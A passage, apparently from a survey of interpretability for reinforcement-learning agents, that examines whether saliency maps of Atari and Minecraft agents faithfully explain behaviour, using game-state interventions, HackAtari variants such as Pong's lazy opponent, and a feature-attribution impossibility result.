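*Interpretability in Action* (2024) reports that plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps of VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft, pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Running cascading randomisation on guided backpropagation maps of the Seaquest agents would test the edge detector claim directly and require no further training.

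## Changing the game state to test what a map seems to show

A saliency map can depend on an agent's trained weights and still lead people to a wrong explanation of its behaviour. Researchers can test an explanation by changing the game and checking whether the saliency and the agent's play change as the explanation predicts. Atrey and colleagues developed a general method for this and applied it to three claims about agents that play Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. None of the claims was fully supported. The results are good evidence against the claims but weaker evidence against the maps, because a faithful map should change if the agent reacts differently to the altered game.

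### From a map to a prediction

All three claims use a fixed form from Atrey and colleagues. Each links salient concepts (X) to a learned representation (R), which the network computes from the pixels, and a resulting behaviour (B). People can observe the saliency of X and the behaviour B, but R is a guess about what connects them.

| Game | What is salient (X) | What the agent has learned (R) | Behaviour (B) | Change to the game |
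|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Bricks | To identify a partly finished tunnel | Steers the ball towards it | Move or mirror the wall |
| Amidar | Displayed score | To use the score as a guide | Follows similar paths in every game | Alter the score |
| Amidar | Enemy | To identify enemies close by | Avoids collisions | Move the enemies |

A trained agent's weights are fixed, so R is too. Atrey and colleagues argue that the saliency of X should therefore stay much the same when a change to the game preserves the meaning of X. They measure the saliency of X as the average saliency in a box around the object. For each claim, they drew gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps of an agent trained with A2C for 40 million steps. A2C agents have no Q-values, so object saliency here measures changes in the network's action scores.

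A network with fixed weights computes the same function on every screen, but that function may still treat a tunnel on the left differently from one on the right.

### Three kinds of intervention

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they change.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding adversarial noise |
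| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Teleporting the player |

"Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for an intervention that unintentionally changes something else that matters. Whether an intervention is fat-hand depends on the claim being tested. Shifting the wall in Breakout leaves the tunnel intact but changes its distance from the paddle, so the shift is suitable for testing a claim about tunnels but is fat-hand for a claim about that distance.

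Most saliency methods distort the agent's input, which can give a different result from changing the game itself. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares saliency with a method that changes one feature of the state and lets the effects spread to other features. The two are equivalent if the feature does not influence other features, the policy is deterministic and there are no outside variables. The displayed score in Amidar probably comes close to meeting the first condition, but a brick in Breakout does not, because removing it changes where the ball goes next.

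Editing the game state may produce a screen that the agent never saw in training. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which uses an editable version of Amidar, distinguishes off-policy states from unreachable ones. The researchers produced off-policy states by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, while unreachable states are those the agent can't have encountered in training. A wall of bricks shifted sideways is unreachable, and so is an Amidar game that starts with 3,000 points. Atrey and colleagues' objection to masked images therefore also applies to some of their own screens, although the edited screens still show a coherent game that a person could play.

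### ToyBox

The standard Atari emulator makes such edits difficult because it runs the original game without providing a readable list of objects and positions. In *ToyBox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) therefore began rewriting Atari games so that researchers could edit the game state. A researcher can pause a game, export its state, move a brick or an enemy, and let the agent continue from there. The game then draws the new screen by its usual rules.

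The suite grew to cover Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, but the copies are not exact. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) checked them by training agents with three algorithms and ten seeds each. Agents reached similar scores in the original and rewritten versions of Breakout and Amidar. Scores for Space Invaders were not comparable, because the rewritten game has only the first level. HackAtari, a later toolkit, alters the original games rather than rewriting them.

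### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The Breakout claim builds on Greydanus and colleagues' observation that tunnels were salient. Atrey and colleagues started from a frame with high saliency on a tunnel. They mirrored the wall of bricks, then mirrored the wall, ball and paddle together. Both changes altered the pattern and strength of the saliency around the tunnel. Shifting the wall sideways also changed the saliency, as did moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the wall. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location, so its appearance when a tunnel formed did not prove that the tunnel caused it.

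The agent's behaviour may depend on location too. Foley and colleagues tested two PPO agents, trained for 10 million and 50 million steps. For each brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short of completion. They then timed how long each agent took to hit the remaining brick, with 30 trials per brick. An agent that aims at tunnels should finish any of them quickly, but the median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The first agent tended to send the ball to the right side and the second to the centre column, whatever the wall looked like. *Graying the black box* describes a DQN agent that carved its tunnel on the left.

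If an agent prefers tunnels in one place, a faithful saliency map should change when the tunnel moves elsewhere. The ToyBox experiments suggest that such a preference could explain Atrey and colleagues' result, but those experiments used different agents. Atrey and colleagues report how the saliency changed but not where their A2C agent then sent the ball, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether the map was wrong.

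The network's design gives a further reason to expect differences. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, but the layers after it are dense, with a separate weight for each position. In simplified form, a unit in the first dense layer computes

$$h = \sum_p w_p\,\phi_p$$

where φ_p is the strength of some feature at position p and w_p is the weight for that position. If a tunnel moves from position p to position q, the network multiplies its feature by w_q instead of w_p. Nothing in the design makes the two weights equal, and an agent that has mostly seen tunnels at p has had little opportunity to learn a useful w_q. Mirroring also changes the features themselves, because the filters need not be symmetrical.

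Mirroring a scene should swap the roles of LEFT and RIGHT, but this swap does not explain the uneven maps. Perturbation saliency sums the squared changes over all actions, so swapping two terms leaves the total the same. A policy that treated both sides alike would therefore have produced a mirrored map.

### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own sprite. Atrey and colleagues thought of two explanations. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or it might use the score to look up its next move, since Amidar runs the same way every time. They altered the score in four ways:

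- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at a value between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and subtracted between 1 and 20 at every step.

Atrey and colleagues tracked reward and saliency over the first 1,000 steps and averaged the results over 50 samples. All four changes affected the total reward, by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score followed a pattern very close to that of an ordinary game. They conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, because it was almost the same whether the agent played well or badly.

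That conclusion is sound, but the maps also got something right. They marked the score as something that affects the agent's output, and changing the score changed how the agent played. Steady saliency is also what one would expect if the network kept using the score in the same way. Suppose an invented agent goes left when

$$d = 0.01x - 1$$

is positive and right when it is negative, where x is the score. At 150 points, d is 0.5 and the agent goes left. After a reset to 0, d is −1 and it goes right. The gradient of d is 0.01 in both cases. The map stays the same because the computation is the same, and the action changes because the input did.

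Atrey and colleagues also tested whether larger changes in reward went with larger changes in saliency. The complete results from Atrey and colleagues give these correlations (r), relative to the unaltered game:

| Change to the score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency | Gradient saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated resets | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random values | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
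| Fixed value | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The paper's text contradicts its table. The text describes the object saliency correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes, but in the table, only the fixed score gave an insignificant result (p = 0.20). The other three p-values are 0.00015 or smaller. Two of the perturbation correlations and all four gradient correlations are also significant. The most likely explanation is that "insignificant" is a slip for "significant".

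The mistake has little effect on the argument, because the correlations are weak. Even the largest, 0.286, accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation. The p-values are also smaller than they should be. They match a calculation that treats 1,000 successive steps as independent, but total reward and saliency probably change little from one step to the next. If the 1,000 steps contained only as much information as 50 independent ones, the p-value for the largest object saliency correlation would rise to about 0.05.

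Part of the positive correlation could come from how the researchers handled deaths. When an agent died before step 1,000, they carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero. An early death therefore lowers both reward and saliency compared with an ordinary game, which raises the correlation even if saliency among living agents doesn't change. Recomputing the correlations using only the steps on which the agent was alive would show whether deaths contributed to them.

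### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. To check this, they first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and measured each enemy's saliency and its horizontal plus vertical distance from the player. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured the saliency again. If nearby enemies are more salient, distance and saliency should be negatively correlated.

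| Enemy | Object, observed | Object, after moving | Perturbation, observed | Perturbation, after moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

For object saliency, the paper's text reports no correlation in the observed frames, but its table shows significant correlations in opposite directions for enemies 3 and 4. Enemy 4 was more salient when close, and enemy 3 when far away. The figure for enemy 2 looks like a misprint. With 1,000 frames, an r of −0.298 would be highly significant, yet the table gives p = 0.35. An r of −0.0298 would give that p-value, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Object saliency therefore offers little support for the claim, apart from the result for enemy 4.

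Perturbation saliency supports the original impression better. All five enemies were somewhat more salient when closer, and all five correlations are significant by the same calculation. After the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation remained only for enemy 1 (p = 0.01), which was salient more often than the others and therefore provided the most altered frames. Enemy 1 is a weak exception to Atrey and colleagues' description of this result as no correlation.

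In ordinary play, Amidar's enemies follow fixed loops and the agent tends to repeat its route, so distance and saliency can rise and fall together because both change with time. Moving an enemy is useful because it breaks that link. Smaller samples after the intervention do not seem to explain the whole drop in correlation. For enemy 5, the printed r and p-values imply roughly 130 to 150 altered frames, which gives a 95 per cent interval for the post-intervention r from about −0.14 to 0.20. The value in ordinary play, −0.217, lies outside that interval.

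The comparison is still not quite equivalent, because the researchers moved only enemies that were already salient, whereas the observed frames include all of them. Leaving out enemies with low saliency reduces the variation in saliency and can weaken a correlation. If the agent's input includes earlier frames, an enemy moved for a single step may also seem to jump. The gradient results after moving the enemies are unusable as printed, because every slope, correlation and p-value is 0, and a correlation of exactly 0 should have a p-value of 1. The saliency may not have varied in those frames, in which case the correlation is undefined.

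The claimed behaviour is also doubtful. Tosch and colleagues tested an A2C agent that had learned Amidar with enemies on fixed loops. They gave the enemies other movement rules, including random turns and chasing the player on sight. The agent initially coped well even when enemies started close by, but only because it used the jump button to get past them. Without jumping, it died quickly under every rule except the fixed loops. Tosch and colleagues infer that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid them. A faithful saliency map of such an agent need not brighten as an enemy approached.

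### Whether a failed claim discredits the map

Huber, Limmer and André note in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that if a claim fails, the map may have misrepresented the agent, or people may have misread a good map. Atrey and colleagues' prediction that saliency will stay stable assumes that the map is faithful, that the claim is true, and that the agent applies what it has learned to the altered screen. Unstable saliency shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one.

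Huber, Limmer and André also object that the method takes a lot of human effort, since people have to inspect maps to form a claim and to check it. The objection is fair for forming claims but less so for checking them, because Atrey and colleagues measured saliency in fixed boxes and calculated correlations. Someone still has to design a suitable change to the game for each claim.

Atrey and colleagues' best reply is already in their discussion, where they accept that an agent may divide the world into quite different concepts from those a person sees, and treat this mismatch as part of what their method tests. If dense layers make a network treat left and right tunnels differently, the general claim that "the agent has learned to aim at tunnels" is false, even though the architecture explains why. A person who relied on the original map would still have expected the wrong behaviour after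 the wall moved.

This reply supports the test of the claim but leaves open whether the map is faithful. Recording the agent's behaviour in the same experiment would help to distinguish a wrong claim from an unfaithful map. If the agent keeps sending the ball through the moved tunnel while the saliency there disappears, the most likely problem is the map. If the agent sends the ball to the old place, saliency on the tunnel should fade in a good map. The test of nearly finished tunnels already provides the behavioural part of this experiment.

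The evidence is also narrow, covering one training algorithm, one network design and two games. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary because they were studying explanation methods, not these particular agents. That is reasonable for a demonstration, since a few counterexamples are enough to show that a convincing interpretation can be wrong. These counterexamples support the advice to use saliency maps for exploring and to test the resulting claims separately, but they do not establish how often such claims fail or whether a DQN or PPO agent would give the same results. Atrey and colleagues also expect repeated interventions to work poorly on agents with memory, because earlier changes to the game could influence later responses.

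### Earlier tests that did not start from saliency maps

None of the three tested claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey began with an ordinary saliency map. The survey lists two of them under object saliency, but Annasamy and Sycara, who made those two claims, had built a DQN that stores 20 "keys" per action, each tied to a fixed Q-value. The agent compares the current screen with the keys and averages their Q-values, giving more weight to closer matches. A decoder can turn a key back into a picture that shows roughly what kind of screen the key represents.

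For Ms. Pac-Man, these pictures showed yellow blobs in different places for different actions, which prompted the test with the extra pellet. For Space Invaders, they suggested that the agent relied on particular combinations of ship and alien positions, which prompted the test with the inverted formation.

The invaders test is more convincing than the pellet test because the agent's old strategy clearly failed. The agent may have left one pellet behind to avoid a detour, and the experiment doesn't show how often it skips ordinary pellets. The reconstructed pictures were also an imperfect guide. Choosing actions by similarity to them matched the agent's real choices at most 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing among nine actions.

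The third claim concerns the Seaquest agent that ran out of oxygen. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) describe how they generated the low-oxygen screens that made them suspicious. They trained a network to compress each of 10,000 game frames into 100 numbers and rebuild the frame from those numbers. They then searched for values of the numbers that produced frames where the agent's output had a chosen property, such as a high Q-value for one action. Atrey and colleagues describe the follow-up as collecting more saliency samples from several runs, but Rupprecht and colleagues let the agent play and looked at what killed it.

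Rupprecht and colleagues did use saliency to train their generator. An ordinary generator tends to lose tiny objects such as the ball in Pong, so they used guided backpropagation maps to give salient pixels more weight during training. They then had agents play while seeing only rebuilt frames. In Pong, the agent's average score was 14 with real frames, −8 with frames from an ordinary generator and 4 with the saliency weighting. Adding a training term that made the agent respond to rebuilt frames as it did to real ones brought the score back to 14. The gain from −8 to 4 suggests that the maps marked something the agent needed. But in Q*bert, the weighting raised the score only from 26 to 28, far below the 64 with real frames.

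Rupprecht and colleagues applied the same approach to a driving agent trained in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully. They generated scenes in which the agent expected little future reward. These included other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none showed the car about to hit a person, which suggested that the agent did not treat pedestrians as a danger. When the researchers then made the pedestrians cross while looking at their phones, the agent ran into them.

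### Similar tests on other networks

Maps have done better in some later tests. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) studied networks that predict reward from the screen instead of choosing actions. They used saliency maps to suggest what a network relied on, then tested those suggestions with altered inputs. In one simple grid game, a player earned a reward for covering a goal block. The gradient map highlighted almost only the screen after the move, although the earlier screen is also needed to apply the game's rule, because it shows where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had instead learned to predict a reward whenever no goal block is visible.

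When the researchers deleted the goal from the screen, the network predicted a reward of nearly 1 although the player had reached nothing. When they added a second goal, it predicted nearly 0 even though the player had just reached one of the two. These results confirmed what the researchers had inferred from the map, a rule that few people would have expected.

Another Atari experiment, similar to the Amidar score test, removed the displayed score from Breakout and Seaquest. Perturbation maps had highlighted the ball in Breakout and the score in Seaquest. Removing the score left the Breakout predictions unchanged but made the Seaquest predictions much noisier, because Seaquest updates its score immediately while Breakout updates it one step after the reward. The maps correctly indicated which network would react to the change, but not how the reaction would affect behaviour. An agent trained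 on the noisy Seaquest predictions still performed somewhat comparably in the real game.

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), perturbation maps of agents playing Sonic the Hedgehog highlighted the timer and scoreboard, which track progress through a level. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points of reward, so the display contained enough information to memorise the training levels. Covering the display during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network architecture and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. This shows that the display was a harmful shortcut for both architectures, but because the test required retraining the agents, it doesn't show how the original agent would have reacted to a covered scoreboard.

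None of these studies repeats the Breakout or Amidar experiments with a different training algorithm. Beylier and colleagues come closer with a test on recoloured bricks in Breakout.

Interventions also work on much larger agents, although random behaviour makes the results harder to interpret. *Interpretability in Action* describes experiments with VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters that usually starts a game by chopping down a tree. The researchers thought it might recognise trees by superficial features, as image classifiers often do. They used invisible barriers to fence in a villager wearing brown clothes, and placed leaves and logs overhead. In about 30 per cent of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, apparently mistaking it for a tree trunk.

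Another experiment shows that a single run can be misleading. The researchers gave VPT enough logs at the start to make a crafting table. On the first try, it picked up the logs, dropped them and went looking for trees. This didn't happen again until more than 500 episodes later, and in most of the other episodes VPT used the logs as intended.

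## Why similar maps can hide different strategies

A saliency map can mark the right objects without showing how the agent uses them. The clearest example is Pong, where the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down and so indicates the ball's height. An agent can return the ball by using either the ball or the opponent's paddle. A map that highlights both is consistent with several strategies, some of which fail if the opponent behaves differently.

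### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found this shortcut in a SCoBot, an agent whose decisions people can read. A SCoBot receives a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as distances, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In one Pong frame, the tree's choice depended largely on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. The opponent's paddle tracks the ball with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded positions every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

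They then tested ordinary convolutional networks. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21. Agents trained with PPO averaged 16.4 over three seeds, compared with −20.7 for random play. Saliency maps of PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggests that the agents track the ball and aim past the opponent. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, both kinds of agent scored about the same as random play.

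In a second variant, the "lazy" opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back, so its paddle gives no information about the ball's height when the agent needs it. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO agents' scores fell from 16.0 in ordinary Pong to −12.6 against the lazy opponent, a loss of about 21 points to 8. Agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start scored 18.1 against it. The variant is therefore no harder to learn, and the drop comes from what the original agents had learned.

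The lazy opponent is also a cleaner test than the invisible one. If a paddle is hidden or masked, the agent might fail only because the picture is strange. With the lazy opponent, every object looks normal and only the combination of positions is unusual. A third result shows that the cue is unnecessary. When Delfosse and colleagues retrained the SCoBot with the opponent removed from its list of objects, the SCoBot scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the version that could use the opponent. It could also play when the opponent was invisible.

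### What the map leaves out

Delfosse and colleagues say that these results cast doubt on both the faithfulness and the granularity of saliency maps. The case against granularity is stronger. If an agent reads the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, a faithful map should highlight that paddle, and the maps did. Masking the opponent to compute object saliency produces the same image as one frame of the game with the invisible opponent. The map can therefore show that the opponent matters, but people have to supply the reason, and a human player would watch the opponent in order to aim past it.

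Most maps also discard the direction of an effect. Suppose that moving the opponent's paddle up by 10 pixels makes each of two agents shift its own paddle by 2 pixels. An agent that copies the opponent would shift up, while one that aims away from the opponent might shift down. A method that squares the change gives a score proportional to 4 in both cases, so the opponent's paddle looks equally bright on both maps.

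Even a correct impression of which object matters most can lead to a wrong prediction. Take an invented agent that places its paddle at height

$$t = (1-w)\,b + w\,e$$

where b is the height of the ball, e is the height of the opponent's paddle and w is the agent's reliance on the opponent. In ordinary play e is close to b, so t is close to b for any w between 0 and 1, and the agent returns the ball. If w is 0.2, the gradient is 0.8 for the ball and 0.2 for the opponent, and a map would show the ball four times as bright. Now let the opponent stop 60 pixels away from the ball's height. The agent's target is off by 0.2 × 60 = 12 pixels. Its paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it can afford an error of only about 8, and it misses. A viewer who concluded from the map that this agent mainly uses the ball would be right, but would be wrong to expect it to cope with a lazy opponent.

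### HackAtari's larger test

The Pong variants belong to HackAtari, which, unlike ToyBox, alters the original games. It edits the console's memory while a game runs. Researchers work out which memory cell controls a property of an object, such as its colour or position, and overwrite that cell. The right cell can be hard to find. In Pong, two cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle. Changing one moves the paddle, but changing the other has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. To make the opponent lazy, the program keeps restoring the paddle's old height while the ball is moving towards the agent.

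Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used the toolkit to test agents on 32 variants of 17 games. They mostly chose variants that should be easier than the original game or equally hard. The agents had trained only on the original games. Six kinds of agent learned from pixels: DQN, three methods derived from it (C51, MDQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once. Other agents received information about objects, as either images with the background removed or lists of positions. Each agent played 30 episodes of each version over three seeds.

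To compare games with different scoring systems, the researchers measured the change in performance relative to random play:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M' - R') - (M - R)}{|M - R|}$$

M and M′ are the agent's scores in the original game and the variant, and R and R′ are the corresponding scores for random play. A value of −100 per cent means the agent plays no better than random in the variant. Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong, so PPO's fall from 18 to −15 is a change of −85 per cent, while IMPALA's fall from 9 to 6 is a change of only −10 per cent.

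The table shows scores in the original game and the variant for a selection of players.

| Player | Pong, lazy opponent | Breakout, red paddle and ball | Freeway, stopped cars | Kangaroo, no enemies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 → −15 | 123 → 4 | 27 → 0 | 9,669 → 19 |
| i-DQN | 19 → −18 | 259 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 |
| PPO | 18 → −15 | 391 → 4 | 31 → 8 | 13,525 → 0 |
| IMPALA | 9 → 6 | 303 → 76 | 33 → 35 | 6,244 → 0 |
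| PPO, background removed | 18 → 12 | 216 → 99 | 33 → 0 | 112 → 0 |
| People | −15 → −12 | 8 → 10 | 18 → 36 | 460 → 2,431 |

Every kind of agent did significantly worse over the whole set of variants. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20 per cent. IMPALA still scored above expert human level on average, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. The other pixel-based agents lost more. Agents that received object information mostly coped with new colours, but many failed when the gameplay changed.

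### Architecture or training algorithm

Blüml and colleagues conclude that changing an agent's architecture, or how it reaches decisions, affects its ability to adapt more than changing the training algorithm does. Results for SCoBots and agents with object information support this, since these agents also learned with PPO. In Pong, removing the background from the input cut the loss against the lazy opponent from 33 points to 6. The comparison is imperfect because the agents without a background trained for 40 million frames and the pixel-based ones for 200 million.

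IMPALA is weaker evidence because the name refers to both a training algorithm and its network. The paper is also inconsistent about PPO's network. Its main text says that every pixel-based agent except IMPALA used the standard DQN network, but its appendix describes an IMPALA-style network for PPO. If the appendix is right, PPO and IMPALA differed mainly in how they learned, so their very different results in Pong would point to the training algorithm. The researchers suggest that IMPALA copes better because of features of its training, such as smoother policy updates.

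Agents with the same network can also differ widely. In a Fishing Derby variant that moves the fish to different sides, DQN's score fell from 32 to −90, while i-DQN's fell only from 32 to 20, although both used the DQN network. The two sets of agents came from different public collections, so details of their training could also explain the gap. The study clearly shows that the form of the input matters, but it does not separate the effect of the network's layers from that of the training algorithm.

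### What the human players add

An agent's score could fall just because the variant is harder, so Blüml and colleagues also tested people. Their final data cover 128 players and 15 games, with one variant of each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and then the variant for 15 minutes each. Average scores were higher on the variant in 13 games. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars, and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

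The comparison favours people because they always played the variant second, after more practice, and could learn while playing it, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. In Pong, people improved from −15.2 to −12.2, but the 95 per cent intervals overlap heavily and practice alone could explain the gain. The gain amounts to 55 per cent on the researchers' scale only because people started so close to random play. Even after PPO's score collapsed to −15, it was similar to people's scores. The human results support the claim that most variants are not harder, but they are weak evidence on whether people play better than the agents.

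### What falling scores can show about maps

Blüml and colleagues found that an agent can score highly in the original game with a strategy that fails after a small change to the game. Because they measured performance and not saliency, their results cannot show what the agents' maps looked like, whether people could have used them to foresee the failures, or how often maps mislead people. Answering those questions would require making maps of the same agents in the original games and using them to predict performance on the variants before anyone saw the scores.

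A drop in score doesn't always reveal a misleading visual cue either. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to her joey, but agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys for points. Removing the monkeys removes that source of points, so a map that highlighted them would have helped predict the failure. Delfosse and colleagues also found that PPO agents trained from scratch on this variant scored 0, so the remaining reward is hard for PPO to find. Pong is much better evidence of a shortcut, because PPO learned the Pong variant easily when trained on it.

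### The Attribution Impossibility theorem

Pong's two cues are nearly interchangeable during training, so an agent can earn about the same reward by relying on either. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no single ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are correlated, as these cues are, and equally good models can rank them in opposite orders.

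The theorem concerns models from the same training procedure. Let φ_j(f) be the importance of feature j in model f, such as its average saliency. The three conditions are:

- A ranking is faithful to f if it places j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model, so that retraining cannot change it.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

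"Faithful" here means only that the ranking agrees with the importance scores, not that the scores reflect what the network uses.

The proof also needs what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, the first is more important in one model, f, and the second is more important in another, f′. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other. Suppose it places the first higher. Because the ranking is stable, it must use the same order for f′, but being faithful to f′ requires the opposite order, which is a contradiction. Placing the second feature higher leads to the same contradiction with f.

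Two equally good models can disagree. Suppose the correct output is y = x₁ + x₂, where the features x₁ and x₂ have the same average and spread and are almost always nearly equal. One model learns f = 2x₁ and the other learns f′ = 2x₂.

| | x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | f | f′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Typical case | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
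| Correlation broken | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

The error of f is x₁ − x₂ and that of f′ is x₂ − x₁, so the two errors are the same size on every input. When the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.996, as in Pong, the squared error is only about 0.2 per cent of the variance of y. But the gradient map of f assigns all the importance to x₁, and that of f′ assigns it all to x₂. Both maps are correct, so a single ranking of the features for both models must either be wrong about one model or rank the features as tied. If the two features stop moving together, the models' outputs diverge.

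The proof is very short, and Caraker and colleagues say they kept it simple on purpose. Most of the substance is in showing when the Rashomon property holds. They also report that feature rankings were unstable in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. To address this, they average the importance scores over many retrained models, which produces ties between interchangeable features. In the example, each feature has an average of 1, which fairly summarises what the training procedure produces but describes neither model.

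### Which premises hold for agents that learn from images

Applying the theorem to Pong is an inference, because Caraker and colleagues state it for supervised learning and rank features by their overall importance in a model. The proof uses only models and their importance scores, so it would also work for attention profiles, or for the object saliency of several agents on one fixed frame, provided some of the agents rank the objects in opposite orders.

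Caraker and colleagues show that opposite orders must occur under certain conditions. Training must involve chance and have no built-in preference among the features. Swapping two features must leave the data and the task unchanged, and if training can produce a model, it must also be able to produce the swapped version. Atari agents meet the first condition, chance in training, since different seeds give different agents. The correlation also exists, at least between the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong.

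The symmetry conditions fail because the ball and the opponent's paddle look and move differently. The ball is small, flickers and moves in two dimensions, whereas the paddle is larger, stays in one column and lags behind the ball. Swapping them therefore does more than relabel a convolutional network's inputs, and either cue could be easier for the network to learn. According to Caraker and colleagues, the impossibility holds for neural networks if training makes one feature in each group dominant and chance determines which one. An agent also creates its own data, so if it learns to hit shots that the opponent cannot reach, the heights of the ball and paddle will match less closely in the frames it sees.

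The task itself is not symmetrical either, because the agent has to meet the ball, but the penalty for using the opponent is small. Suppose the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels that the agent's paddle can cover, and the opponent's height has the same average and spread. With a correlation of 0.996, the two heights typically differ by about 4 pixels. In the invented rule above, the typical error is then 0.8 pixels for w = 0.2 and 3.2 pixels for w = 0.8. Both are well within the paddle's 8-pixel margin, so reward only weakly favours the agent that uses the ball more.

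Agents trained with the same setup but different seeds may not actually differ in whether they rely more on the opponent or the ball. Against the lazy opponent, the 95 per cent interval for PPO's score over three seeds was −17 to −13, which suggests that all three agents relied on the opponent to some degree. If every agent relied more on the opponent than on the ball, one ranking could be faithful, stable and complete after all. But the rule with w = 0.2 also fails against the lazy opponent, so we cannot tell from the scores which object an agent relied on more. Settling this would require measuring each agent's reliance on both.

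### Reading agreement and disagreement between maps

Two agents can have similar saliency maps but reason differently. If one agent gives the opponent's height a weight of w = 0.05 when choosing its target and another gives it w = 0.2, both maps show a bright ball and a dim opponent. But when the lazy opponent is 60 pixels from the ball's height, the first agent's target is 3 pixels off and it returns the ball, while the second's is 12 pixels off and it misses. Agreement between seeds is also weak evidence, because several agents can share a flawed shortcut, and their maps will then agree.

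Different maps do not show that one agent plays better. The two models in the example have opposite maps and equal errors. Among real agents, PPO scored 18 in ordinary Pong both with and without the background in its input, but against the lazy opponent it scored −15 with the background and 12 without it. The two versions must have used the screen differently to reach the same score in the ordinary game. Faithful maps of them should therefore differ, and that difference would be neither noise nor a sign that one agent was less skilled at the original game.

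To tell such agents apart, researchers need frames in which the two cues disagree. They could hold the opponent's paddle at various heights relative to the ball and record where the agent places its own. If the agent follows the invented rule, these positions give w. For example, if the opponent is 60 pixels above the ball and the agent settles 12 pixels above the ball, w is 0.2. An agent that aims away from the opponent would tend to settle on the other side of the ball, so this test would also show the direction of the opponent's influence, which a squared saliency score discards.

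## Measuring saliency across many trained agents

Sundar compared one Rainbow agent with one VPN agent, so the difference between their saliency maps could have come from the architectures or from chance in training. To tell which, researchers need many agents of each kind and numerical measurements instead of pictures. Three projects have done this for Atari agents. *Attention Trajectories*, by Beylier and colleagues, first posted in November 2025, is the most thorough comparison of training algorithms. It found that agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar attention profiles than agents trained with different ones. One difference between the algorithms also corresponded to how well the agents coped with a changed game.

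### Breakout strategies and human gaze

Greydanus and colleagues had compared maps from several stages of training by eye, and saw saliency in Breakout start out unfocused and settle on the ball and paddle. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* put numbers on this process. The researchers trained a DQN agent on Breakout six times and saved each network 200 times, once every 100,000 weight updates (one epoch). They gave every saved network the same frames, recorded from the play of a fully trained agent, and used LRP to compute

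$$r = \frac{R_o / A_o}{R_f / A_f}$$

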